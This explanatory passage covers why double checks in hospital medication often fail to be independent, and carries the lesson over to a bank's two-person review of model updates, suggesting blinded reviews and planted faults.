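In practice, double checks are often far from independent. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, an article from an Australian health research centre, summarises a study that observed 298 nurses caring for children in hospital. Of the 5,140 doses they gave, 3,563 required a double check, but only about 1% of those were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse had given the second information about what to expect. The study found no significant link between the required double checks and fewer errors, but it included so few independent checks that it provides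 little evidence about them.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed why nurses skip or weaken double checks. It found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse all contributed. Responsibility may also be spread between the two checkers, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A bank that requires two signatures for each model update could easily have the same problems, especially if the second person reads the first's conclusion before signing.

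The bank could hide the first reviewer's conclusion until the second has recorded their own. It could also plant known faults and tell each reviewer how many they found. Airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans, partly because screeners who rarely see real weapons tend to miss them. These measures take time and money, and Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checking only in higher-risk situations. The bank might use two independent reviewers for each new version of the model, but only one for an ordinary loan.
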